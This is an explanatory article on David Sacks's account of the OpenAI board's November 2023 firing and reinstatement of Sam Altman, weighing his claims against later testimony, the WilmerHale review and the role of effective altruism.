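# David Sacks on the OpenAI board's firing of Sam Altman in November 2023

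## The firing of Sam Altman and who David Sacks is

OpenAI is the American AI company that released ChatGPT in November 2022. On Friday 17 November 2023, its board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. By the following Wednesday he had the job back, under a mostly new board. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and podcast host, called the directors incompetent and concluded from the episode that putting a nonprofit in control of an AI company does not make AI safe. About a year later Donald Trump, then president-elect, chose Sacks as his adviser on AI, which is one reason his view of those five days still gets attention.

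### OpenAI's structure in 2023

The crisis is hard to understand without knowing OpenAI's unusual legal structure. Its founders, who included Altman and Elon Musk, set it up in 2015 as a nonprofit to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, benefits all of humanity. The research needed more capital than a nonprofit could raise, so in 2019, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the organisation created a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's control.

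From then on, OpenAI had two main layers. The top layer was the nonprofit, whose board had legal authority over everything below it, including the power to dismiss the chief executive. The lower layer was the subsidiary, which took in investors' money and gave staff a financial stake. Microsoft, the biggest backer, had agreed to put in about $10 billion in cash and computing credits in return for a minority stake in the subsidiary, with no seat on the nonprofit's board. Unlike shareholders in an ordinary company, OpenAI's investors could not elect or replace the directors.

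OpenAI also limited what investors could earn, under terms described in *Non-profit motives*, an article from the week of the crisis. Profits above a cap went to the nonprofit. The company could also reinvest all its profits until it had built AGI, and AGI itself was not supposed to earn anyone a return. Microsoft's licence covered only "pre-AGI" technology. The board would decide when OpenAI had reached AGI, so the board members who could fire the chief executive could also, in principle, shut investors out of the most valuable thing the company might make.

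The charter told directors to represent humanity, where most boards represent the people who put up the money. On the eve of the firing three of the six directors were independent, and those three held no equity in OpenAI. (All of this describes 2023. OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, and the subsidiary is now a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests.)

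### The six directors

The board that fired Altman was smaller than it had once been. When OpenAI announced the subsidiary in 2019, it listed eight directors, five of them from outside the company. Three of those five, Holden Karnofsky, Reid Hoffman and Shivon Zilis, had gone by November 2023. So had Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman who joined later. That left six people:

- Sam Altman, co-founder and chief executive
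- Greg Brockman, co-founder, president and chairman of the board
- Ilya Sutskever, co-founder and chief scientist
- Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora
- Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur
- Helen Toner, director of strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group

Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner removed Altman. OpenAI's bylaws let a majority of directors remove any other director by written consent, without warning or a formal meeting. The four were a majority of the six-member board. At the start of 2023, when Hoffman, Zilis and Hurd were still directors, a majority would have required five votes.

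Of the four, Sutskever had the most standing among the staff. He had studied at Toronto under Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern neural network research. He was one of the three creators of AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that led much of the field to take up deep learning, and he had worked at Google Brain before helping to found OpenAI. D'Angelo ran his own technology company. He and McCauley had both been on the board since at least 2019. Toner was the policy specialist, with a degree in chemical engineering and a master's in security studies. Commentators soon took an interest in her and McCauley's ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort.

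### Five days in November

On 17 November, Altman was in Las Vegas for the Grand Prix when the directors told him over a video call, at around noon Pacific time, that he was fired. He had five to ten minutes' notice. Sutskever then told Brockman, and the public announcement followed within the hour. In OpenAI's statement (2023), the directors wrote that a review had found Altman "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had hindered their work. They gave no example. An internal memo ruled out "malfeasance", and the fuller reasons came out gradually over the following years.

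The directors made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. They removed Brockman as chairman but expected him to stay on as an employee. He resigned within hours, and three researchers also resigned: Jakub Pachocki (the director of research), Aleksander Mądry and Szymon Sidor.

On 18 November, a day after the firing, the directors were already discussing Altman's return. Microsoft, which had received almost no warning of the dismissal, wanted him back, as did the investment firm Thrive Capital. Neither could vote the directors out, but both had influence over OpenAI's money and over where its staff might go next. The directors agreed in principle to resign, then let the deadline pass.

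On 19 November, Altman and Brockman went to OpenAI's offices to negotiate, with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as mediator. According to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, Murati, the directors' choice to replace Altman, championed the effort to reinstate him and Brockman. The directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, co-founder of the company that became the video-streaming site Twitch. He does not seem to have been their first choice, since two other technology executives reportedly turned down offers, and Dario Amodei, who runs the rival AI company Anthropic, declined a deal that might have merged the two companies.

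On 20 November, Microsoft announced that it was hiring Altman, Brockman and several of the departed researchers to start a new AI research team. The same day, OpenAI's staff published a letter threatening to resign unless the board did. Eventually 745 of about 770 employees signed it, including Sutskever, a board member who had helped remove Altman three days earlier. He also apologised publicly for his part in the removal.

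The two sides reached a deal late on 21 November, and Altman was chief executive again on the 22nd. Sutskever, McCauley and Toner left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, became chairman, and the economist Lawrence Summers took the third seat. But Altman and Brockman returned without their board seats, and Altman accepted an outside investigation of his conduct. He rejoined the board in March 2024, after the investigation ended.

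### The letter and the share sale

97% of the workforce signed the letter, but most of them had a good deal of money at stake that week, so their agreement doesn't settle who was right.

When Altman was fired, OpenAI's staff were waiting for a secondary sale, in which a buyer purchases existing stakes and the cash goes to the sellers rather than the company. Thrive Capital was to lead the purchase at a valuation of about $86 billion. Employees with large stakes had no public market to sell them on, so the sale was a chance to turn them into cash. The firing put that in doubt. Mass resignations might well have ended the sale, but a threat to resign would save it if it brought Altman back. The sale went ahead after his return. Thrive was also one of the investors pressing for him to be reinstated.

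This doesn't prove that people signed for the money. Many of them plainly admired Altman, and the directors had given staff almost no reason to support his firing. Threatening to leave also carried little risk because staff could join Microsoft's new team. Toner said in May 2024 that many employees had feared retaliation if they did not back him. Any of these motives could have led someone to sign, so we can't tell from the number of signatures which ones mattered. The letter is good evidence that the board had lost the staff's support and could not run OpenAI without Altman, but it is hardly any evidence about whether he had been candid with the directors, since few signers could have known.

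### David Sacks

Sacks was born in Cape Town in 1972 and moved to Tennessee as a small child. He studied economics at Stanford and law at the University of Chicago. In 1999 he left the consultancy McKinsey for the startup that became PayPal, where he led the product and later became chief operating officer. eBay bought PayPal in 2002 for $1.5 billion. PayPal's early staff founded or funded so many other companies that the press called them the "PayPal Mafia". Sacks's next success was Yammer, a workplace messaging service that Microsoft bought in 2012 for $1.2 billion.

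Years before the OpenAI affair, Sacks had himself replaced a founder removed by a board. In January 2016 the board of Zenefits, a human-resources software company in trouble with regulators, asked Sacks, who had invested heavily in the company, to become interim chief executive. The founder and outgoing chief executive, Parker Conrad, said he had been forced out unfairly and compared what Sacks did to a "coup". Sacks stayed ten months and settled with the regulators.

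In late 2017 Sacks co-founded Craft Ventures, a venture capital firm that managed about $3.3 billion by 2023. He became better known through *All-In*, a podcast on business, technology and politics that began in March 2020. His co-hosts, Jason Calacanis (who moderates), Chamath Palihapitiya and David Friedberg, are also investors. When Sacks talked about OpenAI in November 2023, he spoke as an investor and podcaster and held no public office.

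By then he was also a long-standing ally of Elon Musk. The two knew each other from PayPal, and Sacks was an early investor in Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. In May 2023 he moderated the event on Musk's social network at which Ron DeSantis launched his presidential campaign. Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and started a competitor, xAI, in 2023.

Sacks later held a stake in xAI, but the evidence doesn't support using it to explain what he said about OpenAI in November 2023. The stake appears in disclosures from his time in government. Axios (2025) reported in June 2025, from a White House memo, that he was apparently selling his holdings in AI companies such as xAI and Meta. It is unclear when he acquired the xAI stake, and the company was only months old when OpenAI's board fired Altman. His friendship with Musk at that time is well documented, but a financial interest in a direct rival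 of OpenAI is not.

Sacks entered government through Trump's 2024 campaign. He gave money to Hillary Clinton in 2016 and backed DeSantis in 2023, then hosted a fundraiser in June 2024 that raised around $12 million for Trump. On 5 December 2024, Trump gave him a newly created post covering AI and cryptocurrency (Lai and Lowenkron, 2024, *Trump names David Sacks as White House AI and crypto czar*).

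The job was part-time, and Sacks seems to have wanted it that way. A letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website cites press reports that the role shrank because he would not give up Craft or go through Senate confirmation. He remained a partner at Craft and served as a "special government employee", which limited him to 130 days of work a year.

That arrangement drew complaints about conflicts of interest for as long as it lasted. Sacks and Craft disposed of more than $200 million in crypto holdings, according to *U.S. crypto czar’s $200 million portfolio held Bitcoin, Coinbase, and Robinhood* (Weiss, 2025). By December 2025 he no longer held the xAI, Meta and Amazon stakes, but he and his firm still had more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI, according to The Public's Radio's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments*. The White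 House had issued waivers to allow this. Kathleen Clark, who studies government ethics at Washington University in St. Louis, called them a "sham".

Sacks left his post as AI and crypto czar on 26 March 2026. Reuters reported that he told Bloomberg Television he had reached the end of his time as a special government employee. Mitchell (2026) noted in *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar* that his 130 days in that role had not been consecutive, which is how they lasted fourteen months. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, is now AI czar. Trump announced his appointment on 4 October, according to NPR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026).

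Sacks still co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology and appears on *All-In*, but his informal influence may matter more. Basu (2026), in *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda*, described him in September as a powerful outside adviser with direct access to the president. In the spring, after a new Anthropic model alarmed officials, the White House considered a 90-day government review of the most advanced models before release. Sacks and industry leaders objected that three months was an eternity in AI and that the delay would help China. Trump then weakened the plan.

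## Sacks's account of the firing, tested against later evidence

Sacks gave his fullest account of the firing on *All-In* on 1 December 2023, nine days after Altman got his job back. He had already commented in public during the crisis. On 20 November he joined Calacanis's other podcast to explain why the situation was so unprecedented in Silicon Valley, according to the episode notes for This Week in Startups' *OpenAI Chaos Continues with Sunny Madra and David Sacks* (2023). He also posted about OpenAI on X. Musk replied that the directors should explain why they "felt they had to take such drastic action", as All Things AI's *OpenAI in meltdown* recounts. Sacks made the same complaint at length on *All-In*. (Anyone checking his words should know that the automatic transcript of *All-In Podcast E155* labels him "Tucker Carlson", after the episode's guest, who had left before the hosts turned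 to OpenAI.)

### What Sacks thought had happened

Sacks said the best theory was that the firing was triggered by Q* (pronounced "Q star"), an OpenAI research project on mathematical reasoning. Reuters had reported that the directors received a letter about it shortly before they fired Altman. Sacks said that earlier language models predicted the next word and were bad at maths, but Q* could supposedly reason mathematically. So far it worked only at grade-school level, but it was very accurate and would improve with more computing power. He saw it as a major step towards AGI because physics, chemistry and cryptography depend on mathematics. He also doubted it was a coincidence that Altman was reportedly in the Middle East at the time, raising billions for a company that might make chips for such models.

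On this theory, the directors, especially Sutskever, were already worried about Altman's many outside projects when they had a "moment of panic" about Q*. They fired him without thinking it through and didn't explain why, and the pressure on them grew with each day of silence.

Sacks described Altman's return as a "textbook counter coup operation". In his account, the staff's heart emojis and declarations of love softened a threat to leave for Microsoft. He took their repeated, friendly-sounding posts that OpenAI was nothing without its people as a warning that they could make the company worthless and set up somewhere else.

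Sacks was kinder about the directors individually than about the board. He did not think money motivated Sutskever, even though a secondary sale was about to happen. He thought Sutskever wanted to keep OpenAI intact and recanted once he saw that firing Altman was destroying it. Sacks seems to have agreed when Palihapitiya praised D'Angelo. He never named Toner or McCauley, but referred to them as "the two others", who came from nonprofits and were "just not very familiar", presumably with how boards work. That description fits Toner better than McCauley, who was a technology entrepreneur.

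### The competence dilemma

Sacks's main argument is that the directors were incompetent whether or not they had good cause to fire Altman. If they had cause, they didn't explain it, and if they had none, they shouldn't have fired him. This argument doesn't depend on Q* or on how able the directors were.

Sacks thought directors should never fire a founder whose company is doing well unless they have a "smoking gun", and that if they have one they must say so. The OpenAI directors did not say they had one, so he guessed that they didn't and had been "overly hasty".

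A few minutes later he guessed instead that the directors probably had good reasons, rooted in Sutskever's philosophy of AI safety, and that their mistake was failing to defend them. He said they should have written a manifesto setting out their values. The two guesses are just about compatible, since a sincere worry about safety is not proof of misconduct, but they lead to different verdicts on the firing. If the directors had nothing solid, they should have left Altman alone, but if they had good reasons, the decision may have been right and only the communication bad. The dilemma let Sacks condemn the board without choosing between these verdicts.

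### The directors' case

Toner gave the first detailed account from the directors' side in a podcast interview in May 2024. For years, she said, Altman had withheld information from the board, misrepresented what was happening at the company and in some cases lied outright. She offered four examples:

- **ChatGPT.** The directors learned of its launch from Twitter. Taylor and Summers later replied in The Economist that OpenAI had released it as a research project, using a model that had already been available for more than eight months.
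- **The OpenAI Startup Fund.** Altman owned this investment fund and did not tell the directors, while claiming to be an independent board member with no financial interest in the company. OpenAI's answer was that he had no financial interest in the fund either, and that putting it in his name was a quick, temporary arrangement. By April 2024 he no longer owned it.
- **Safety processes.** Altman repeatedly gave the directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety checks, so they could not tell how well the checks worked.
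- **Toner's own seat.** After she published a paper in October 2023 that criticised OpenAI, Altman lied to other directors to try to get her off the board.

Toner accepted that Altman could always give an innocent-sounding explanation for any one incident. But after years of such incidents, she said, all four directors who fired him had concluded that they couldn't believe what he told them.

More evidence came from Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which alleged that the company had abandoned its charitable purpose and went to trial in spring 2026. Toner told the jury that the board had learned of ChatGPT from social media, and that she was used to directors not hearing about things, according to the Daily Journal. Zilis, a director at the time, recalled that the board "voiced extreme concern" that ChatGPT had been released without any communication to it (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former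 technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). She is hardly neutral, since she works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children. McCauley testified to "buckets of concerns" about Altman's leadership, including lies, resistance to oversight and repeated crises, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). She added that the board was hearing of a toxic culture in which others copied his dishonesty.

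Murati's testimony is harder to dismiss because she had wanted Altman to stay. She said he would tell one person one thing and another the opposite, and was sometimes deceptive with her. In one case he told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board, which was supposed to review models before release. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Under Threat of Perjury* that when a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth about this, Murati answered "no". She now runs a competing AI company and so has her own interests, but her testimony is first-hand evidence for Toner's complaint about safety processes.

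Murati was also the main source for the most important document in the affair, a 52-page memo by Sutskever. On its first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of pitting them against one another. Sutskever wrote the memo because the independent directors (most likely D'Angelo, he thought) had asked him for supporting screenshots, most or all of which came from Murati. Sutskever believed that firing Altman was the right response. Toner testified that Sutskever's and Murati's concerns had materially advanced the board's own, according to The Verge (2026).

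Sutskever's testimony under oath in October 2025 showed that he had not checked much of the memo. For example, he wrote that Y Combinator, the startup accelerator Altman once ran, had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Sutskever had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from another OpenAI executive, Brad Lightcap, but he never asked Lightcap about it. He also never asked Jason Kwon, the executive whose opinion Altman had supposedly misreported in a dispute over whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a safety review. Sutskever said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

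Altman denies the central charge. At trial he called himself "an honest and trustworthy business person", blamed the conflict partly on "misunderstandings" and said "I was not trying to deceive the board" (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*, 2026). The Mendocino Voice reported that when Musk's lawyer listed Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley as witnesses who had testified that he lied to or misled them, Altman said he did not agree. The jury rejected Musk's suit in May 2026 (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026), but the suit concerned OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit origins, so the verdict doesn't establish whether Altman was candid with his directors.

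The best evidence on Altman's side is the outside investigation he accepted when he returned. The law firm WilmerHale interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents for a committee chaired by Taylor and Summers. The firm found that the directors had not fired Altman over worries about safety, security, the speed of OpenAI's work, the company's finances or what it had told outsiders such as investors and customers. Taylor and Summers added that in six months of almost daily contact they had found Altman "highly forthcoming".

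According to OpenAI's own summary from March 2024, the review found that a breakdown in trust led to the firing and that the directors had acted within their discretion, although Altman's conduct did not require them to remove him. The review helps Altman less than it may seem to, because a board can have a decent reason to fire someone without being obliged to. The finding about trust also leaves the directors' public explanation largely intact, since they had said from the beginning that the problem was candour.

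### Q*

The Q* theory has held up worst of Sacks's claims, mainly because the letter reached the directors only a few days before 17 November, too late to have started the effort to remove Altman. Sutskever testified that he had spent about a year gathering evidence against Altman, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). In his deposition he said he had considered removing Altman for at least that long, but it was not feasible until most of the directors were no longer "obviously friendly with Sam". That changed after several directors left in 2023. Toner said the board was already talking "pretty seriously" about firing Altman in late October.

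Fortune (2026) reported that Toner also testified that there was "no one single cause" for the firing, and WilmerHale ruled out the pace of development as a reason. The departures and the memo explain why the directors acted when they did. Q* adds little to that explanation, though it may well have alarmed some people at OpenAI.

Sacks offered Q* only as the best theory available when the directors had told the public almost nothing. His mistake still matters because it makes Sutskever look like a scientist who was frightened by a discovery. Sutskever seems to have been much more patient and calculating than that.

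Sacks's later guess about the directors' "good reasons" was partly right, because safety did matter to them. Sutskever told the court that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including building safe AGI. McCauley said there were growing doubts about the board's oversight just as the stakes for safety were about to rise. The directors cared about Altman's honesty partly because they thought they were overseeing a dangerous technology. Even so, to persuade anyone, they needed to publish an account of specific things Altman had done rather than a manifesto on AI safety.

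### The missing smoking gun

Sacks guessed that there was no smoking gun, and in the literal sense he was right. Toner and Sutskever both described a pattern of behavior, and no single act came out, then or later, that would by itself have forced a board to fire its chief executive.

His rule that a board needs a smoking gun to fire a chief executive is much less convincing. Directors depend on the chief executive for most of what they know about a company. They can't do their job if they stop believing that person, and many small incidents can destroy trust as thoroughly as one big one. This is especially true for a board whose purpose was to oversee safety.

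David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, took a similar view at the trial. He said it is unacceptable for a nonprofit's chief executive not to give the board complete and reliable information, and that directors may dismiss a chief executive who isn't advancing the mission. Musk's lawyers, who were paying him $1,500 an hour, asked him to assume that their version of events was true, so his opinion about what a board may do isn't evidence of what Altman did.

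A weaker version of Sacks's rule is easier to defend. People who already distrust someone tend to find patterns in ordinary behaviour, and much of this pattern reached the directors through one executive's screenshots. The pattern could still be real, but the directors should have checked it more carefully than they would have checked a single damning document.

### Haste

Sacks's charge that the firing was hasty is largely right, and the best evidence is Sutskever's deposition. Sutskever said the process that led to the firing was "rushed" and attributed this to the board's inexperience "in board matters". Sacks had said something similar about Toner and McCauley, although Sutskever was describing a board that included himself.

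The details support Sacks's account. Sutskever's memo suggested several people for the directors to talk to, but he didn't know whether anyone had done so. It had not occurred to him to talk to the people named in it. OpenAI's summary of the WilmerHale review also said that the directors had moved quickly, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond.

The directors were also unprepared for what came next. Sutskever had expected the staff not to feel strongly either way. By that weekend the directors were discussing a merger with Anthropic and the possibility of Amodei running OpenAI. At trial, Toner called this "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options", according to Lopatto (2026). Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the idea, and recalled Toner as the most supportive of it. That the directors were considering this a day or two after the firing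 suggests they had no settled plan.

Sutskever had wanted Altman out for a year, though, and the others had been discussing it for weeks, so the decision itself was not sudden. They rushed the checking beforehand and the preparation for the aftermath.

### Whether silence could be justified

Sacks's dilemma leaves out the possibility that a board has good cause to fire someone and also a good reason to keep that cause private. The OpenAI directors were arguably in that position.

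Secrecy made sense before the firing. Sutskever sent his memo by a form of disappearing email and kept it from Altman because he thought that Altman, if he learned of the discussions, "would just find a way to make them disappear". After the firing, publishing the memo would have exposed Murati, the new interim chief executive, whose screenshots filled it. According to Toner, other employees also feared retaliation. Anyone who publicly accuses a famous executive of lying must also consider the risk of a lawsuit.

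But these reasons don't apply to everything the directors could have said. They had learned of ChatGPT from Twitter, and Altman had not told them about the Startup Fund. They knew both facts first-hand, so citing them would not have exposed an informant, and Toner cited both publicly six months later.

The directors could also have explained themselves in private, so confidentiality is a poor excuse for failing to convince the people they put in charge. Murati pressed them for a fuller justification and did not get one that satisfied her. "OpenAI was at catastrophic risk of falling apart," she said of those days. Shear, whom the directors chose to replace her, threatened to resign unless they gave him evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*.

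Sacks's dilemma fails as a general argument, because some boards do have to keep quiet, but its conclusion is close to right about OpenAI's board. The directors had a case and explained it badly, which did great damage. This is a judgement on how they carried out the firing, and it leaves open whether they were right to want Altman gone.

### The staff revolt

Sacks said it would be a mistake to see the staff's revolt as a spontaneous groundswell. Some evidence supports this. McCauley testified that the directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say "There's been an evil coup". But her evidence is second-hand, and calling colleagues after the firing is much less than planning a mass resignation. Altman probably did encourage the revolt, but it is unclear how far he ran it.

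Sacks was on firmer ground about Sutskever, whose change of sides did the directors great damage. Sutskever testified that he signed the staff letter to try to keep the company from being destroyed, which is almost exactly what Sacks had guessed. He also said in his deposition that he had not been concerned about losing his equity. People do tend to say that. But Sutskever had once turned down $6 million a year at Google to join OpenAI, as ABC7 News reported, which is better evidence than his word. (His stake has since grown to about $7 billion.)

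The "counter coup" description also gives Altman too much credit. Sutskever recalled a meeting that week at which OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied, in substance, that it would be consistent. That is a defensible reading of the charter, which put humanity first. But the executives had just heard a director accept the end of their company, and Altman did not have to organise their reaction.

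## How far Sacks blamed effective altruism

On the available evidence, Sacks did not blame effective altruism (EA) for Altman's firing in November 2023, though many of Altman's supporters did. He criticised directors who came from nonprofits, and he guessed that a philosophy of AI safety lay behind the firing, but no known statement of his from that time names EA. He has since attacked the movement, but does not seem to have used the firing as evidence against it.

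### The directors' ties to the movement

Effective altruism (EA) began with the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord. Some of its members came to believe that preventing catastrophes such as pandemics, nuclear war or runaway AI should take priority over more immediate causes. EA groups were therefore paying for research on the long-term dangers of AI well before ChatGPT existed. The biggest funder of this work was Open Philanthropy, a foundation backed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

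Toner used to work at Open Philanthropy. Her role was to help increase its grants from $10 million a year to more than $200 million, according to The Daily Beast's *How AI Doomerism Caused OpenAI’s Sam Altman Firing Fiasco*, an opinion piece that blames EA for the whole affair. She had spoken at EA conferences, and the Georgetown centre where she worked in 2023 had started with nearly $100 million from Open Philanthropy. She had also taken over her OpenAI board seat from Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's co-founder, who had joined after the foundation gave OpenAI $30 million.

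McCauley was on the UK board of the Centre for Effective Altruism, along with MacAskill. She and Toner were on the board of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group that grew out of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

Shortly before the firing, OpenAI told the technology site VentureBeat that "none of our board members are effective altruists," Gizmodo reported. The statement was misleading because both women had worked in the movement, though perhaps neither called herself an effective altruist.

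D'Angelo's ties were much weaker. He had worked with Moskovitz at Facebook and was on the board of Moskovitz's software company, Asana. The news site Semafor counted this as "deep ties" to EA. Obsolete's *Is Effective Altruism Really to Blame for the OpenAI Debacle?* disputed that. None of the long-time EA members its author asked thought D'Angelo was one of them, and his name had never come up on the movement's main online forum, where Toner's had come up 87 times and McCauley's 24. Forum mentions are a crude measure, but a business connection to an EA donor is hardly a deep tie to the movement.

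Fortune (2023) said it was unclear whether Sutskever belonged to the effective altruism movement. He did take the danger of AI seriously. The Atlantic reported that he had commissioned a wooden effigy of an "unaligned" AI and set it on fire. Fortune (2024) wrote that he and Altman had both "paid lip service" to EA principles.

Belief in AI risk is a poor test of who belongs to EA. In May 2023, Altman and D'Angelo both signed a public statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. That test would count Altman as an effective altruist, along with the directors who fired him.

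### Who blamed the movement in 2023

EA was easy to criticize that November because a jury had convicted Sam Bankman-Fried of fraud earlier in the month. Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed crypto exchange FTX, had been one of EA's biggest donors.

Vinod Khosla, OpenAI's first venture investor, was among the most explicit critics. He had put in $50 million. He told *Artificial* (2024), a Wall Street Journal podcast series, that within 24 hours he was convinced there was "a kooky board that was doing kooky things". By then he had talked to Altman, but the directors had explained almost nothing.

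Khosla then wrote an opinion article for The Information, which disclosed his firm's investment. He argued that the directors' "religion" of effective altruism, and its misapplication, could have delayed enormous benefits from AI, such as free doctors for everyone. He also mocked Toner's job title as the kind that gives people a false sense of understanding innovation. He may have been sincere, but he was also an investor defending a large stake, and he had judged the directors before he could have known why they acted.

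Marc Andreessen, another prominent venture capitalist, said less himself but shared other people's open accusations against EA. On Saturday 18 November he posted "E/acc!", according to *Billionaire ‘techno-optimist’ Marc Andreessen is tweeting up a storm about Sam Altman* (Lichtenberg, 2023). The term is short for "effective accelerationism", a movement that wants innovation and capitalism to advance as fast as possible and whose name is a play on EA's. Andreessen also reposted a thread that began with Matt Parlmer, the founder of a Michigan company, telling "doomer people" that they had wasted their chance on a "ridiculous stunt". An account called "Beff Jezos" replied that infiltration had always been the plan, and advised people to keep boards friendly to e/acc rather than EA.

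Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the crypto exchange Coinbase, more bluntly called the firing an "EA, decel, AI safety coup" ("decel" is slang for someone who wants to slow technology down).

The same explanation was useful to Altman's campaign to return. Chris Lehane, a crisis-communications specialist who later became OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, was advising Altman that weekend. *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, a summary of a New Yorker investigation published in April 2026, reports that Lehane wanted Altman's side to fight hard on social media and presented the firing as the work of effective altruists who had gone rogue. At least some of the talk about EA was therefore public relations, though Khosla and Andreessen could easily have reached their views without Lehane's help.

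### What Sacks said in 2023

Sacks posted the same weekend that Altman should get his job back and that "founders and investors who have skin in the game" should replace the directors. The post mentions neither EA nor the dangers of AI, but Lichtenberg took it as a sign that Silicon Valley was tired of doomers in general and nonprofits in particular. Lichtenberg was right about nonprofits, since Sacks also wanted OpenAI's nonprofit turned into an ordinary company.

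Sacks's appearance on Calacanis's podcast, This Week in Startups, three days after the firing adds nothing more explicit. The podcast lists the topics as the board's failure, Altman's incentives and Silicon Valley's standard company structure. Sacks and Calacanis also talked in a live audio session on X, which Calacanis later recalled as being about criticism of venture capitalists. Neither conversation seems to have a public transcript, so Sacks could have mentioned EA in passing.

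On *All-In* on 1 December, Sacks came closer to blaming EA, but he still didn't name it, Toner or McCauley. Listeners who had followed the news would have known that "the two others" from nonprofits had EA ties, but Sacks complained only of their inexperience and didn't accuse them of following an ideology.

When Sacks did talk about ideology, he attributed it to Sutskever. Khosla thought the directors' beliefs were the problem, whereas Sacks was willing to call their reasons good but faulted them for not defending those reasons.

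In *All-In Podcast E155*, Sacks said that people without a profit motive pursue "political agendas" instead. He may well have had EA in mind, but he presented this as a lesson about human motivation, and it would apply just as well to a nonprofit with no connection to EA. He didn't name EA, though it had been in the headlines for two weeks and the friends he was talking to would hardly have objected. The simplest reading is that he thought OpenAI's structure was the main problem and didn't much care which beliefs replaced the profit motive.

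### The posts he deleted

Sacks had also expressed some of the worry that people in Silicon Valley were mocking as "doomerism". In posts that he reportedly deleted, he said that he favoured faster technological progress but found "something unsettling" about OpenAI's declared mission to create AGI. He doubted that the "safety movement" would attack OpenAI so much if the company didn't keep announcing this aim. He thought the mission was fine if it motivated staff to make good products, but that the chance of their actually creating AGI was "a reason for concern".

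These posts come from the article *OpenAI's nightmare* (Goldman, 2024), published two days after Trump chose Sacks as his adviser. Goldman doesn't date them, so they could be from before or after the firing, and we can't infer from them what Sacks thought that week. They do show that at some point before December 2024 he considered AGI a real and worrying possibility.

Sacks was already hostile to regulation by then. When President Biden issued an executive order on AI in October 2023, less than three weeks before the firing, Sacks wrote that America's great asset had been a "completely free and unregulated market for software development", and that this had "just ended". Someone can find AGI unsettling and still oppose regulation because they think government would make things worse.

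The deletions also weaken the case that he never blamed EA in 2023, because other posts of his about OpenAI may be gone too.

### His later attacks on the movement

Sacks campaigned against EA and the companies he associates with AI fears mostly during his time in government. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI*. He meant that the company was frightening people to get rules that would help it and hurt startups. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that working with startups had changed Anthropic's views on regulation, and that it saw the importance of a federal standard.

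A month later Sacks named EA directly, claiming that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of EA billionaires had paid for a campaign to turn Americans against AI (Roytburg, 2025, *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*). He relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who traced more than $1 billion to a small group of donors, with Open Philanthropy "by far" the largest. As evidence that this "propaganda money" had worked, he cited polling in which 83% of Chinese respondents but only 39% of Americans saw more benefit than harm in AI.

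That comparison doesn't show what caused the gap. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about EA, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and job losses, which are not the dangers the donors talk about. If he is right, the donors' money doesn't explain the public's mood well.

Sacks wrote about Anthropic again in March 2026, saying on X that Biden's AI staff had gone to work there as soon as the administration ended. MRC Free Speech America (2026) reported that the post had nearly 60 million views.

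Sacks does not mention the firing of Altman in any of these attacks, which is surprising because it would have been a strong example for the argument that EA donors secretly steer the AI industry. Open Philanthropy had once employed Toner, and its co-founder had held her board seat before her. The weekend after the firing, the directors discussed a merger with Anthropic. Sacks posts a great deal and may have made the connection somewhere, but it has not been a visible part of his case. It would be wrong to present his 2025 views as his explanation for the 2023 firing.

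### Whether the ties mattered

The people closest to the decision denied that a dispute over safety had caused it. Toner said when she left that the decision was about "the board's ability to effectively supervise the company", according to Gizmodo's *The Old OpenAI Board*. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* quotes two more denials from that weekend. Chief operating officer Brad Lightcap told staff that the firing was not a response to anything in OpenAI's safety practices. Shear, the second interim chief executive, wrote that the directors had not removed Altman over "any specific disagreement on safety".

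Toner had her own reputation to protect, and Lightcap was passing on what the directors had told executives. Shear had a strong reason to find out the truth before he took the job, although he too soon demanded evidence from the directors. The denials are more credible because the WilmerHale review, which Altman's new board commissioned, later also concluded that safety concerns had not led to the firing.

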